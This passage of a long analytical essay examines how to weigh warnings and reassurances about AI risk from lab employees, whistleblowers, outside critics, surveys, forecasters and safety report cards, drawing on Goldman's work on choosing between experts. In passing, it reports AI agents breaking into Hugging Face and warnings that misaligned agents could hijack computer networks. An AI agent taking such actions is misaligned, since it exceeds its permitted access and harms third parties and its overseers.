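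Confidentiality can also make internal debate more honest. OpenAI's research leaders say that safety debates happen there every day, are often highly critical, and depend on trust. An engineer who expects her memo about a safety problem to reach a newspaper may write it more cautiously or not at all. Her managers, and any evaluator who later read the files, would then know less about the problem.

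Transformer reports that executives worry strong whistleblower protection would let staff release trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have used that argument to lobby against laws containing such protection, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, though Anthropic publicly supported the California law that passed in 2025. Like the labs' case against admitting evaluators, the argument is weaker against confidential reports than against publication. It does not support non-disparagement clauses, which forbid even criticism that contains no secrets.

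Some lab researchers say they can speak freely. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, also writing as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the pacing statement, including her own, and guessed that the signers were 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading labs.

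These examples are good evidence that lab employees can express alarming opinions under their own names, but much weaker evidence that they can share the facts behind those opinions, which outsiders need to check them. Like employees' other public statements, this testimony overrepresents people who feel free to speak, because those who don't are less likely to say so. Korbak's dismissal doesn't show that he was wrong about his freedom to criticise, since OpenAI says it dismissed him for something else. Still, his colleagues can no longer cite him as an outspoken critic who kept his job.

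### Whether staff trust the internal channels

OpenAI published its policy for handling internal complaints in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Under its original arrangements, complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in December 2025, and OpenAI has since updated its policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, compared the published channels at seven labs. Its *AI labs' internal channels* reports wide differences in which concerns the channels cover, how they protect people from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are.

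In *Call on AI companies*, AIWI says many of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and it published the findings as part of a campaign for companies to disclose their policies.

A proper survey would help, and AIWI has developed an anonymous one with Coventry University. It asks lab employees which channels they know and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but nobody has yet published a figure for how many employees trust the channels. The survey will have problems. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, and AIWI has to infer from indirect checks whether a respondent works at a lab. Employees with a grievance may be keener than others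 to answer, and the most frightened may not risk it.

AIWI also reviewed the cases of six named whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, whose AI ethics research Google executives blocked after her manager had approved it. According to AIWI, all six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. But these people are known because they went public, so the review couldn't include anyone whose company quietly fixed the problem or anyone who gave up after the first complaint.

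In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws only protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Employees could then avoid relying on the company's own lawyers, but the signatories couldn't oblige any lab to create such a process.

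### What the law protects

California has since met part of that request with SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The developer must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and must share summaries with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with anyone the report accuses. The law also bans some restrictive agreements, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*.

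SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI finds it unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee.

| Rules | Who has protection | For reporting what | Main gaps |
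|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Public and private employees in the state | Violations of any law, to the company or a government agency | Dangers that are legal |
| SB 53 | All employees for violations, covered employees for catastrophic risks | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Contractors, smaller dangers, and legal dangers that other staff notice |
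| EU Whistleblowing Directive | People whose working relationship with the company falls under EU law | Violations of the EU's AI Act, explicitly since 2 August 2026 | Legal dangers, and staff whose contracts fall under other law |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Not yet law |

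SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Sayidali and her co-authors, one of whom founded AIWI, consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. Under SB 53, unless the danger involved a violation, she would have needed a job the law covers and reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. A break-in at one software company might not have seemed serious enough.

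An employee who took the same concern to METR could have less legal protection. SB 53 protects reports to authorities inside or outside the company, and it isn't clear that a nonprofit evaluator counts as either. Whether employees are free to have the kind of contact with outside experts that led to the dispute at OpenAI may therefore depend mostly on the company's own rules.

European rules cover more kinds of people but still focus on illegal acts. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a secure tool that lets people with professional ties to AI providers, including contractors and shareholders, report anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An employee could report, for example, that a powerful model lacks the cybersecurity that the AI Act requires. Many member states treat going public as a last resort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.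 The EU's whistleblower directive protects someone only if EU law governs her relationship with the company, which usually excludes a researcher hired in San Francisco.

The American federal bill would close the largest gap by protecting warnings about dangers that are serious but legal and short of catastrophic. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Even if it passes, an employee would have to show that her warning was the reason for her dismissal, and the company would usually hold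 most of the evidence.

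## The incentives and errors of outside critics

Labs can't fire outside critics, so they don't need a whistleblower law. But outside critics have donors and readers to please and reputations to protect, and some hope to work at a lab. These interests can sway their judgement about AI, just as owning shares in Anthropic can.

Critics also disagree with each other. Some say labs understate the risk of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Others say labs exaggerate that risk and neglect discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harm that AI already causes. Still others doubt that the technology is advancing as far or as fast as labs claim. Many critics hold more than one of these views.

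### Catastrophe critics

Many people who warn of catastrophe are funded by a few donors who already share the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* examines AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the technology's future. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to see AI as a threat to human existence. Some researchers suspected that this had influenced the survey's questions. Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replied that a complaint about who she was would be hard to answer, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. That is some evidence of her fairness, but it doesn't show whether the donors would have kept funding a group that kept finding the danger small.

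One reader of a Transformer article about the insularity of AI safety research commented that researchers without savings have to fit their work to whoever will pay for it, and advised them to find several sources of income. Another called the article's criticism out of date, saying the field now recruits widely and includes governments, universities and start-ups.

Some of these donors also have ties to the labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He later said publicly that he worried the company was adding to the spread of the technology. A critic who relies on such donors, or hopes for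 a job at Anthropic, has a personal incentive to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, though both beliefs may be true.

Political aims can bias critics too. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, and alarming findings help such a campaign. Elon Musk, who gave the institute $10 million in 2015, signed its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He founded his own lab, xAI, the same year, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Musk later said that he had never expected anyone to pause and had wanted his recommendation on the record.

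Critics can also become attached to a conclusion they have published. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would make it embarrassing for them to announce that the risk had fallen to 5%. But their claim is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so they could change their minds without contradicting the book if the techniques improved enough.

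### Present-harm critics

Present-harm critics often depend on foundations too, though usually different ones. Timnit Gebru founded her research institute in 2021 with money from the MacArthur and Ford foundations, among others. She had left Google after the dispute over her paper; she says she was fired, while the company said she resigned. A few months later, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with her. People who have lost a job this way may be biased against their former employer, but they also know how it treated research it didn't like.

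When Scientific American interviewed Mitchell about the AI Impacts survey, she was working for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download and had a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. But her main criticism was that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, and anyone can check this against the survey's list of conferences.

Present-harm critics compete with catastrophe critics for legislators' time and donors' money, so they gain if people think extinction is unlikely. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and said that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that the different concerns together are a reason for care. Van Erven may be right that the talk is a distraction, but that wouldn't show that the danger is small,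 since a company can benefit from discussing a real risk.

### Progress sceptics

Progress sceptics usually need less funding, since they can write from a university post or earn a living from their readers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. They have a popular newsletter and a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Their subscribers presumably signed up to hear that AI is oversold.

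The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has more at stake intellectually, because he has argued for decades that neural networks, the technique behind today's models, need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than its predecessors at most tasks, and models have kept improving since. Marcus replies that he was writing about problems such as unreliable reasoning and made-up facts, which larger models have not eliminated. He has a point about the essay's subject, but he never said how much progress would count as getting past the wall, so he and his opponents can both claim they were right.

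Many AI researchers have shared his view. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Scepticism about progress also doesn't always suit the labs. Marcus wants them regulated, and their shares would lose value if investors believed him.

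### Academics and industry money

A university post doesn't guarantee independence from industry. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research. Their count doesn't show whether academics with industry money reach different conclusions.

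*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 4,260 people who had written AI papers, and allows a rough comparison of academics with people in industry. When the survey was conducted in the summer of 2024, about 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

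Respondents from firms were more likely than the academics to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%). None of them named the environment, compared with 2% of the academics. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Self-interest could explain that view, and perhaps why none of them named the environment, but not why more of them worried about hype, since their employers profit from it. The groups hardly differed on some questions. For example, similar shares thought that computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks.

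Researchers' main worries varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with their employers. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 2% named hype as their main worry and 5% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who didn't, the figures were 10% and 1%. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities or dates for AGI, so their data can't show whether people in industry expect it sooner. "Industry" also covers many more companies than the few labs that train the most capable models.

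### Who answers surveys about extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues report that only about 3% of their respondents were most worried about existential risk, and call this a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers. AI Impacts instead asked for probabilities in its 2023 survey, and half of 2,778 researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more.

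The two findings can both be true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which she thinks is nearly certain. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), general safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Adding these to the 3% gives about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories.

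Critics of the AI Impacts survey have a better case against its sample and its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined because many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear doom, and some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He also doubted that many respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Mitchell suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people eager to be heard. Grace and her colleagues had tried to address earlier complaints about small numbers by inviting more people from more conferences.

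About 14% of the people invited took part, so the result could be much too high or too low. If researchers who give extinction at least 5% are twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share is a third, and if they are half as likely, it is two thirds. O'Donovan and colleagues have the same problem. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the number of people who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. They also have a position of their own, which is that policymakers should attend to present risks and involve the public more.

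### How well outsiders have forecast AI

Forecasts are a better test of competence than surveys of opinion because they can eventually be checked against events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many topics. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so professional knowledge of a subject gave the experts no clear advantage over good general forecasters.

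Both groups had expected slower progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such a result in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, but the participants also underestimated AI's scores on several other tests.

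The institute's newer panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, has a similar record so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a wave about AI's effect on research and development, concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. By June 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, provided that it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

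Nobody can score the forecasts for 2050 yet, and people who were too cautious about next year's benchmarks may still be right about the middle of the century. The panel also isn't a test of outsiders alone, because its experts include people from industry. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that a February 2026 post summarizing the panel's views made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI overtaking them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in how they are portrayed, but readers can check its objection by comparing the post with the report.

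Some prominent critics have overestimated how quickly AI would improve. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and now among the best-known people warning about AI catastrophe, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He worked part-time for Google when he made the forecast, so it counts against insiders as much as outsiders.

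In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. That November he wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. He added, correctly, that his and his co-authors' estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it, though many readers took the title as the forecast. The scenario has not failed, since its main events are still in the future.

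Catastrophe critics and progress sceptics have both made mistakes, mostly in the direction their other views would suggest. When researchers have systematically scored short-term forecasts of AI's abilities, the forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. That is a reason to distrust confident claims that progress is about to stop, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger, because someone can predict a model's test scores correctly and be wrong about whether it will cause harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

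### Grading labs from public documents

Outside critics also publish report cards on the labs. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark scores up to 3 June and sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them across reviewers in each domain, then across domains.

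| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | D- | No |
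| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | No |

The usual objection is that such grades measure disclosure more than safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency, has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and can't assess something as important as how well a lab protects its model weights from theft.

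The results give the objection some support. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also gives reviewers evidence they can't get elsewhere, and is itself an indicator. Meta came fourth overall despite a D- for current harms, the domain closest to how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better in that domain but finished behind Meta overall.

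But disclosure doesn't explain the whole ranking. The top four stay in the same order without the information-sharing domain, and Anthropic also has the best grade for current harms. The other domains still depend partly on what companies publish, so this is only a partial check.

Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute organised that statement, so companies score higher on its index for supporting its own political demand. If all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain counted equally, the endorsement and the survey together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so the two indicators can't account for its lead. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, a gap that could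 easily have come from answering the survey.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest to grade AI labs. Nothing suggests they own shares in the labs, but Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Both would find it awkward to say publicly that the labs were doing well. The institute openly hopes to create reputational pressure on companies. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether one strict reviewer lowered an average.

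SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, publishes its reasoning in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gave a score, quotations from the framework, reasons and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider".

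These scores measure what companies have promised. SaferAI acknowledges that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that it checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A careful lab with a vague policy would score badly. Written promises still matter because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can, and the ratings show when they do.

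The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to assess frameworks, so the two report cards aren't independent. They still applied very different standards. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34% in December 2025, and the institute's reviewers gave the company a B- in that domain the following summer. Anthropic had revised the framework in between, but the institute complained that the revision weakened its commitment to pause. The order of the companies is therefore more informative than their grades.

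Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company releases models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. His reply explains why the evidence on Mistral was thin, but it doesn't address whether the indicators are fair to open models.

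Tests of behaviour could help settle that question. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker launched in December that compares how models act as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between models, and open ones did worst. The poor marks for open models are therefore probably not just due to missing paperwork, though this doesn't show that Mistral in particular deserved last place.

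Report cards work best when they assess what companies' documents say. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check that claim by comparing the old and new versions of the documents, whatever they think of the institute's politics.

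### Whether the critics' motives cancel out

Averaging the opinions of a lab's employees leaves their shared bias in place, but critics' biases point in different directions and may cancel out. This is the best argument for listening to a crowd of critics who each have an axe to grind. How well it works depends on the question, as the direction in which each group's interests probably push it suggests:

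| | Danger of catastrophe | Speed of progress | Labs' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe critics | Too high | Too fast | Too harsh, except perhaps on labs their donors favour |
| Present-harm critics | Too low | No clear direction | Too harsh |
| Progress sceptics | Too low | Too slow | Too harsh, especially on honesty |

Critics' biases about the danger of catastrophe and the speed of progress can offset each other, but only if the opposing biases are similar in size and get similar attention. If four critics overstate a risk by 20 percentage points and one understates it by 20, their average is 12 points too high. A group of employees who all understate the risk by 10 points would be closer to the truth. Donors and journalists affect how many critics of each kind the public hears, and neither group has any reason to keep the numbers balanced.

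Even critics with opposite motives can make the same mistake, since most of them rely on the same system cards. Critics also often answer different questions. Someone who says AI already discriminates against job applicants isn't estimating the risk of extinction, so averaging her opinion with Yudkowsky's would make no sense.

The argument is weakest on labs' conduct, because all three groups of critics have a reason to find fault. Catastrophe critics can please their audience by calling a lab reckless, present-harm critics by calling it callous, and progress sceptics by calling it dishonest. None of them gains much by reporting that a lab kept its promises. Their agreement that a lab behaved badly is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and adding more critics won't correct the shared bias. The lab's own staff have the opposite incentive.

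## How much weight warnings and reassurances deserve

When a critic calls a lab reckless and an employee calls it careful, most people can't check either claim, because they haven't seen the evidence and often couldn't interpret it if they had. But they can compare the people making the claims, and philosophers have worked out some of what that comparison can show.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked when a novice is justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interests or biases, and the experts' past records.

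An expert's argument rests largely on statements that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But she can see whether an expert answers objections, and one who answers them all probably knows more than a rival who leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them too.

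An exchange in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* shows how a reader might use this test. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. According to the article, OpenAI says it is working on safeguards such as a policy for reporting serious incidents. A reader can see without technical knowledge that this doesn't address his point about audits.

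Credentials show that other experts think someone has mastered a field. The title of chief scientist at a lab is good evidence that someone understands how to build AI models, but weaker evidence that they can forecast a catastrophe.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there on that day will know. Track records also help in judging short-term forecasts of AI's abilities, where critics already have a record, but they hardly help with forecasts of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Humanity's survival would barely count against his estimate,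 because survival is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

Many warnings are also too vague to test. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because he said only that this could happen, he would not be proved wrong if nothing like it happened by September 2027.

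Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices who try to choose the better expert will reliably reach a better-justified judgement. A reader who can't tell which of two experts is more credible can always keep her existing opinion.

### When many experts count as one

Goldman showed that agreement can be worth almost nothing as evidence, though it looks like the easiest kind to use because anyone can count how many people agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers who agree with him.

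Goldman put this in terms of probability. The strength of a piece of evidence is how much more often it turns up when a claim is true than when it is false, known as the likelihood ratio. If two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim, the ratio for the pair is:

[P(X accepts it, if true) / P(X accepts it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If Y copies X regardless of the truth, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Y's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with X when X is right, perhaps because she ran her own experiment or looked for holes in X's reasoning.

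Coady (2006) replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady accepted that counting experts is often a bad idea, but offered a qualified defence of the practice.

Jennifer Lackey raised a related objection in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth is good at logic, his copying her is some evidence that she is. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because a copier who vets his source will agree more often with right answers than with wrong ones, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

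Barnett thinks the weight agreement deserves depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. He imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions who tell it from the bird's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the two methods give different answers for a chicken, an onlooker should consider each answer about equally likely, because the millions who use the strut will all be right or wrong together.

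AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn of a real risk that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they disagree among themselves. Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories on the copy that akrolsmir saved left a public comment, so readers know little else about what most of them think.

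The signatures therefore show broad support for a modest request, not 1,200 separate findings that AI is getting out of control. Many signatories work on the same models and read the same internal reports. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes making up one's own mind from having a different perspective, and argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely. Lab employees may well make up their own minds and still share a perspective, since labs tend to hire people who fit in.

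On the other hand, if Jasmine Wang guessed correctly that 8% to 10% of staff at the leading labs signed, an outsider couldn't have predicted that a particular employee would, so each signature is some evidence about the person who gave it.

Some people with no lab salary to protect have reached the same conclusion. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their independence from the labs removes one source of bias. But they seem to have been reacting to the same reports of misbehaving models that everyone else had read, so their agreement adds less than independent tests would.

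### What a conflict of interest changes

A conflict of interest can change how often an employee would call an unsafe model safe, and therefore how much a reader learns from her reassurance, even though it doesn't show that she is wrong.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that an employee tests each one, then either reassures or warns the public. Suppose also that she gives reassurances for 95% of the safe models and, because of her job and her shares, for 60% of the dangerous ones.

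She then gives 88 reassurances, 76 about safe models and 12 about dangerous ones. After a reassurance, the chance that a model is dangerous is 12 in 88, or about 14%. She gives 12 warnings, four about safe models and eight about dangerous ones, so after a warning the chance is 8 in 12, or about 67%. Her reassurance is still some evidence of safety despite the conflict, but it only lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 14%, while her warning more than triples it.

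Now suppose that warnings also benefit her company, because frightening products sell or because they lead to rules that favour it. She then warns about 30% of the safe models instead of 5%, and about dangerous ones as often as before.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | If she warns about 5% of safe models | If she warns about 30% of safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 20% | 20% |
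| After a reassurance | 14% | 18% |
| After a warning | 67% | 25% |

The likelihood ratio of her warning has fallen from 8 to 1.33. It would take eight independent warnings of this weaker kind to count for at least as much as one of the stronger kind. They won't be independent if the same company incentive lies behind all of them.

Even the weaker warning moves the estimate in the right direction. To ignore a warning completely, a reader has to believe that the employee would have given it just as often about a safe model. The fact that she owns shares isn't enough to establish that. A reader who does believe it should also ignore her reassurances, since they would be equally uninformative.

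Goldman reached a similar view about experts' interests. If a novice has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the rival more. He thought a bias shared by a whole field was worse, because the novice has trouble noticing it and any other expert she consults may share it.

### Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to her own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if she believed it. Sandman (2017), a risk-communication consultant, applies the same idea when he advises people who want to persuade sceptics to choose an expert who leans towards the sceptics' side.

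The invented example shows why this works. Suppose the employee warns about 30% of safe models, 5 percentage points by honest mistake and 25 to gain an advantage. If the consequences of warning become serious enough for her, she stops giving the warnings meant for advantage. The consequences may also deter half of her honest warnings, so that she warns about 20% of dangerous models and 2.5% of safe ones. The public then hears far fewer warnings, but each one again raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous to 67%.

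People who sacrifice a lot to give a warning probably believe it, but they may still be mistaken. Someone who believes that all advanced AI is deadly might give up a fortune to say so, and would have done the same if the models were harmless. To learn anything about the models from her warning, a reader also has to ask what she saw and whether it could have changed her mind.

### Executives

Executives have the most access and the most to lose, but it is hard to tell whether a warning hurts their interests. In a blog post in early September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That includes OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra only days before. But Axios reports that OpenAI also announced an automated research intern the same day and a historic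 mathematical proof two days later. An investor could have read the warning and both announcements as signs of how powerful the company's models had become.

Less than a week after Pachocki's post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The slowdown, a far greater sacrifice for the company, depended on other companies and on governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, so Amodei had little reason to expect a slowdown soon.

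An executive's decisions are better evidence than his essays. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Delay is expensive, so the pause suggests that OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously, although they were also under pressure to respond visibly.

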